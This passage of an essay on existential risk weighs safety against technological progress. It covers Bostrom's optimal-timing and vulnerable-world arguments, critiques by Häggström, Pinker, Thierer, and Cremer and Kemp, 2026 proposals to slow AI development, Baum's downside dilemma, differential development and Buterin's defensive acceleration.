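Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he does not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

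In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar objection by arguing that someone can estimate the effects of launching superintelligence without claiming the right to launch it, just as an analysis can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from them. He added that the processes that actually determine the outcome will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

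This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient can refuse surgery even if the person in the next bed agrees to it. With superintelligence, people who want to wait would run the same risk as those who want to hurry. A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but the minority would still face the risk.

### Slowing AI in 2026

When Häggström criticized Bostrom, he also criticized Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had described many dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* but, in Häggström's account, insisted that pushing ahead was the only way to go.

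On 12 September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

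Outside evaluators would mainly provide information, like the safety tests in Bostrom's model, and need not delay anything unless they find a problem. Coordinating the industry's pace would give researchers more time but also postpone the benefits. If it delayed superintelligence by a month, at most about five million lives would be lost as a result. By that estimate, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares expect delay to lower the risk by far more and would accept a much longer wait.

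Amodei and Bostrom both see value in slowing down, but Bostrom would save most of the delay for when AGI is available. How much they disagree in practice depends on how close AGI is. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, a slowdown now might come near the stage when Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful. If AGI is still decades away, a slowdown now would add delay before researchers had the real system to study.

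ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg pointed to his company's decision to hold back a model and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. If competitors offer similar products, one company's delay deprives the public of little, but it may also do little to postpone a danger that any of them could cause.

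Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs if neither was ahead, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September. The next exchange is due by November. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) that President Trump has said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

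## Whether the field neglects progress or assumes it

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts the people who might die while waiting for a new technology. Defenders of technological progress complain that existential-risk researchers seldom count such losses, and so give advice that is too cautious. Cremer and Kemp make almost the opposite complaint. They think the field's leading writers value the technology of the distant future so highly that they hardly consider giving up dangerous inventions.

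### The charge that researchers undercount benefits

The defenders argue that existential-risk researchers define their subject by what humanity could lose, and that they estimate a technology's hazards in more detail than its gains. They conclude that governments that rely on this research will restrict technology too much.

The premise about estimates has the best support. Chin's pathways for AI risks, for example, lead only to harms, though economists such as Jones weigh both harms and benefits. The premise about definitions is only half right, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. The step from these premises to policy is the weakest part of the argument. A toxicologist who studies only a drug's side effects misleads nobody if other people measure how many patients it cures. A researcher who finds a danger may also recommend a safeguard instead of a ban.

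The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of the charge in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that life has improved enormously by most measures, and that people overestimate danger because disasters are vivid and easy to remember. When someone gives an unprecedented event a probability of 0.01 or 0.001, he thinks the number reflects little more than that person's confidence. He also fears that constant warnings make people give up. In a 2013 survey he cites, most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

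The survey is weak evidence that warnings cause resignation, since people who already feel resigned may be more likely to expect collapse. Relying on memory can also lead people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because nobody remembers one that left no survivors.

Pinker cites the millennium bug as one example of a false alarm. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared widespread failures when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet little went wrong even where people had done nothing to prepare. Much of the money was probably wasted. But some of the faults were real, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears, as with fire insurance on a house that doesn't burn down.

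Bostrom agrees with Pinker that technology has so far done far more good than harm. They disagree about how reassuring that record is. Suppose people have made a billion inventions and discoveries, each with the same tiny chance of destroying civilisation. If that chance were about one in 1.4 billion, civilisation would have had even odds of surviving so far. If people later made three billion inventions a year at the same risk, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of surviving each year. The figures are hypothetical, and real inventions differ in how dangerous they are, but a long run of harmless inventions can still be followed by serious danger.

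### More, Thierer and the progress-studies writers

The philosopher Max More proposed the "proactionary principle" in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He wants people to count the opportunities lost to a restriction as fully as the harm a technology might do, and to judge natural and technological risks by the same standard. Under this principle, a drug regulator would have to give deaths among patients waiting for a medicine as much weight as deaths from its side effects. More also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction.

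Counting lost opportunities is reasonable, and any cost–benefit analysis should do it, but the burden of proof is harder to defend. When nobody has good evidence, the side that must supply it loses, so More's rule has the same fault as a strong precautionary principle, in the opposite direction. He gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, but he also gives priority to immediate and more certain threats. These priorities conflict in just the cases that existential-risk researchers study, such as an engineered pandemic that might kill everyone in thirty years, which is irreversible but also uncertain and distant.

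Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, focuses more on how governments should regulate. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. He says that if officials base policy on the worst cases, the best cases will never happen. His model is the internet, which American officials in the 1990s left largely to private developers. He would restrict an invention in advance only if there were a compelling case that it would do serious harm, such as immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm.

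This is good advice for mistakes that people can correct. When a badly designed shopping site closes, its competitors learn from the failure. Nobody could learn from extinction, as Taleb and colleagues pointed out. Thierer's exception might cover a technology that was likely to kill everyone, but perhaps not one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, even though its expected death toll would be eight million.

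Progress-studies writers worry less about any particular rule than about slow growth, a harm that few people notice. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named progress studies in a 2019 essay, *We Need a New Science of Progress*, and called for research into why some places and institutions produce so many more advances than others. Cowen has calculated that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. One percentage point a year, compounded over 120 years, makes a country about 3.3 times as rich. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, adds that safety is itself an achievement of progress.

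This is a strong reason for anyone now alive to care about growth. Ord argued that whether faster progress benefits humanity in the long run depends on whether it also brings humanity's end closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model partly supports Crawford, because richer people in it spend more on safety, but that support holds only if protection can outpace danger.

### The charge that the field assumes progress

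Cremer and Kemp describe the field's most influential tradition as a "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (the view that there is value in using technology to become more than human) and strong longtermism (the view that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the long-run future). Someone who holds all three views will see a permanent halt to technological progress as a disaster, even if humanity lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years.

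Cremer and Kemp use citation counts to show how influential the approach is. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while Liu and colleagues' paper proposing another way to classify risks had 24. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, and it is unfair to Liu and colleagues' paper, which was published only in 2018. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men, to show how unusual transhumanists are. The survey covers only one association and is weak evidence about researchers who study pandemics or nuclear war.

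Leading authors' recommendations give them better evidence. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but in *The Precipice* he recommends research into safe general AI rather than delaying or stopping development. He also writes that giving up further technology would ensure that natural hazards destroy humanity. Cremer and Kemp cite a best estimate of no more than about 0.05% per century for natural extinction risk. At that rate, humanity would last another 200,000 years on average, and a thousand-year halt would carry a natural risk of about 0.5%. Ord's claim is true over a long enough period, but it is a poor argument against stopping for a century. Cremer and Kemp add that people could build defences against asteroids without developing every other technology.

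They suspect that such authors assume someone will eventually build any powerful technology, whatever governments do. They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention prohibited such methods and seems to have discouraged further research. Governments can therefore give up a military technology, but it is less clear that they would give up one that promised a decisive advantage, since nobody had shown that changing the weather could win a war.

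Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what makes a future good. An analyst could then estimate a pathogen's chance of killing everyone without first deciding whether a billion years without inventions would be a tragedy. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, recruit people with different backgrounds and beliefs, and submit policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks. They cite theoretical work suggesting that varied groups can solve problems better than uniform groups of more able people.

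One answer is that many people reach similar priorities without the techno-utopian beliefs. Shulman and Thornley defend spending on pandemics and AI safety by counting only the benefits to people now alive. Ord also appeals to obligations between generations and the virtues a civilisation should have. Cremer and Kemp accept that such reasons make extinction bad, but not that they show the far future is overwhelmingly important. They are right that these reasons don't show this, but a government can pay for vaccines without deciding how much the far future matters.

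Another answer is that researchers now discuss giving up dangerous technology much more than they did in 2021, when Cremer and Kemp first published their criticism. Katja Grace complained in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had too quickly dismissed slowing its development, which supports Cremer and Kemp's account of that period. Yudkowsky and Soares have since demanded a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

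Citizens' assemblies might not balance the two sides. Future people cannot attend them, and the members might be more cautious than the experts. Cremer and Kemp note that many people already complain that citizens are too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Thierer would probably see this as an argument against the assemblies.

### How both charges could be true

The two sides could both be right about different people, but not about the same recommendation. Thierer could fairly call Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban restrictive, and Cremer and Kemp could fairly call *The Precipice* permissive. But if Ord should have called for a moratorium on AI, he was not too hard on technology.

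Both criticisms could also be right about the same researcher at different steps of an analysis, since someone can undervalue the technology of the next twenty years and overvalue that of the next billion. Someone who follows maxipok might accept a twenty-year delay to a cancer therapy for a slight gain in safety, as defenders of progress fear. The same person would reject a permanent ban on the science behind the therapy if the ban kept humanity from technological maturity, as Cremer and Kemp complain.

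### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's proposal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is a good test of both charges. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

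In Bostrom's main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, whereas real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass and metal, and a few people in every large population would have used the bomb. Bostrom concludes that humanity avoided this through luck.

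Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people in a world of eight billion), or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. That many deaths would be far worse than any past war, but would not have to be an existential catastrophe.

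Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Weapons that let whichever side strikes first survive almost unharmed |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees |
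| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the disaster by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Rivalry can make an accident more likely. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would burn the atmosphere, and had needed ten years to settle the matter. They might still have tested the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Bostrom would class the resulting disaster as type 2a rather than type 0, because better cooperation could have prevented it.

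Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing, and global governance. He thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would amount to permanent stagnation. Changing motives would not help much against type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might lower the risk by only 5 or 10%. The number of such people needed to cause devastation with a new weapon could be one, a thousand or a million, so halving how many there are matters only if the number needed falls between the halved total and the original one.

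The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems would monitor the recordings, and officials would intervene if someone seemed to be preparing mass destruction. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would take less than 1% of world GDP. States would also need strong global governance to deal with types 2a and 2b, since a government that perfectly controls its own citizens can still start a war.

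Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He warns that he says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and world government, and that his argument therefore does not settle whether to build either. The warning is important, but readers still lack much of what they would need to judge the proposal.

Cremer and Kemp read the paper as a dilemma in which humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that everyone needs watching, or stop and lose the future that Bostrom values. This fairly describes how he treats a complete halt, but he does support narrower limits. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, and he thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

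### What liberty and innovation contribute to safety

Defenders of open societies object that Bostrom treats liberty mainly as something attackers can exploit, when free people also invent defences. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and stronger buildings could make a dangerous discovery less deadly.

Faster progress might shorten the time between a new weapon and the defence against it. Suppose the weapon appears ten years before the defence, and each year without the defence carries a 5% chance of disaster. Civilisation has a 60% chance of surviving the ten years (0.95<sup>10</sup>). If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance of surviving it rises to 77%.

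A surveillance state could itself be a danger. Its rulers would have reasons to suppress inventions that threatened their power, including protective ones, and to keep the most destructive weapons for themselves. Governments have killed on a scale that no terrorist group has approached. The Khmer Rouge, for example, caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people.

Cremer and Kemp are far more suspicious of technology, but they agree with much of this. They point out that armies, large technology companies and powerful states create many of the worst hazards and would also control the surveillance. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. They also find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

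These are good reasons not to treat surveillance as the safe option, but they do not show that free innovation would be safe. The example of the ten-year gap assumes that a defence exists and that someone invents it before the disaster. If a single attack is enough to cause the disaster, and attack remains easier than defence, faster innovation only brings the weapon sooner. Bostrom thinks destruction might keep its advantage even at technological maturity. The crimes of past governments are also weak evidence about what individuals would do with weapons they have never had.

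In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests two additions to Bostrom's remedies. The first is to map possible technologies and their connections in advance, as a mechanic knows which groups of car parts are likely to fail. Researchers could then look for black balls before anyone draws them. But the map might also direct an attacker to the most dangerous technologies, a problem Szilard faced when he tried to warn his colleagues.

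The second is to fight totalitarianism, because oppression may create people who want to destroy civilisation. Ćirković takes the idea from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist brutalised during China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence of how often oppression has this effect. By Bostrom's reasoning, a surveillance state that doubled the number of such people would raise the risk only slightly, but a hundredfold increase in their number could raise it a lot.

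### Technologies with a catastrophic downside

It would be easier to choose between safety and progress if people could get the same benefits from safer technologies. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) tries to identify when this is possible. A great downside dilemma arises when a technology would greatly improve human life if it worked but might end civilisation if it failed. Baum compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill might accept if the money could pay for a cure. Whether to take the risk therefore depends partly on how bad life would be without the technology.

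Baum's most detailed case is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles last only about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly while the survivors were already struggling. Baum cites an estimate of 0.1% to 1% for the annual chance of nuclear war. Over two hundred years, that gives an 18% to 87% chance of at least one nuclear war, and global warming could last much longer.

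Baum thinks civilisation might survive ordinary warming but not such a sudden rise. If so, he would want people to do without the spraying, however painful the warming became. He leaves the decision open because scientists know too little about either outcome. The charges that the field neglects progress or assumes it don't fit his analysis well, since he counts the benefits of a risky technology and seriously considers giving it up.

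He also gives existential-risk researchers a reason to care about ordinary progress. Clean energy and less poverty would leave people less desperate and less tempted to risk using a technology that might kill them. Reducing greenhouse gas emissions would help whether or not anyone sprays the particles, because it would limit both ordinary warming and the sudden warming that would follow if the spraying stopped.

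Baum thinks some technologies avoid the dilemma altogether, including efficient and sustainable design, nuclear fusion and space settlement. Bicycles and solar panels clearly fit. Fusion is less clear, because a reactor might help someone make material for nuclear weapons, though Baum expects the danger to be lower than with existing nuclear power. Space settlement is the most doubtful, since Cremer and Kemp cite a warning that it could start an arms race and a large war.

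### Changing the order of inventions

When no safe substitute exists, people might still change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. He argues that researchers and governments should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first or soon afterwards. For example, he would speed up improvements in monitoring disease outbreaks and avoid work on biological weapons. The principle can be useful even if someone will eventually invent everything, because a few years' delay may give people time to prepare.

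Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which inventions will be dangerous, or slow some without slowing others that depend on them. They ask why selective slowing should be easier than a ban. But the principle can include bans on particular technologies, so the disagreement is mainly about how broad the bans should be. Bostrom admits that the principle is difficult to apply, but argues that researchers often have some idea what an invention will do, as they plainly do with a biological weapon.

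The precision of a rule makes a great difference. Suppose a tool for designing pathogens will arrive in ten years and a vaccine against its products in fifteen, so that people will be exposed for five years:

| Rule | Tool arrives | Vaccine arrives | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 |
| Delays only the tool, by four years | Year 14 | Year 15 | 1 |
| Delays both by four years | Year 14 | Year 19 | 5 |
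| Delays the tool by one year and the vaccine by four | Year 11 | Year 19 | 8 |

The last row could describe a rule that careful laboratories obey and dangerous groups ignore. Even the rule that delays both equally makes patients wait four more years for the vaccine, and people are exposed for just as long as they would be without it. Funding the vaccine directly would avoid this problem if the research did not also help someone build the tool.

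### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to focus mainly on protective technologies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, where the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them. His examples include cleaner indoor air to prevent disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He thinks freedom survives more easily where defence has the advantage, as it long has in Switzerland's mountains.

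Defensive technology addresses much of what critics dislike in the vulnerable world hypothesis. Clean air in buildings protects people from an engineered virus without requiring them to wear surveillance cameras, and it also prevents ordinary colds. Pinker, Cremer and Kemp could all support it. But air filters would do nothing about a type 2a danger, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, and some defences would make that danger worse, because a country with a perfect missile shield could attack others without fear of retaliation.

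The approach also fails when one technology creates both the benefit and the danger. A program that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them, and nobody can speed up the first use without speeding up the second. It may then be possible to control who uses the technology instead. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Medical researchers would still get the DNA they needed, though with some delay and less privacy, and the companies could refuse an order for a dangerous virus.

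Such controls are harder to apply to general AI. Baum points out that people could develop it on any sufficiently powerful computer, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials. Giving up all the hardware and software that might lead to it could mean giving up much of modern computing. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, in case humanity needs more time to prepare for superintelligent AI.
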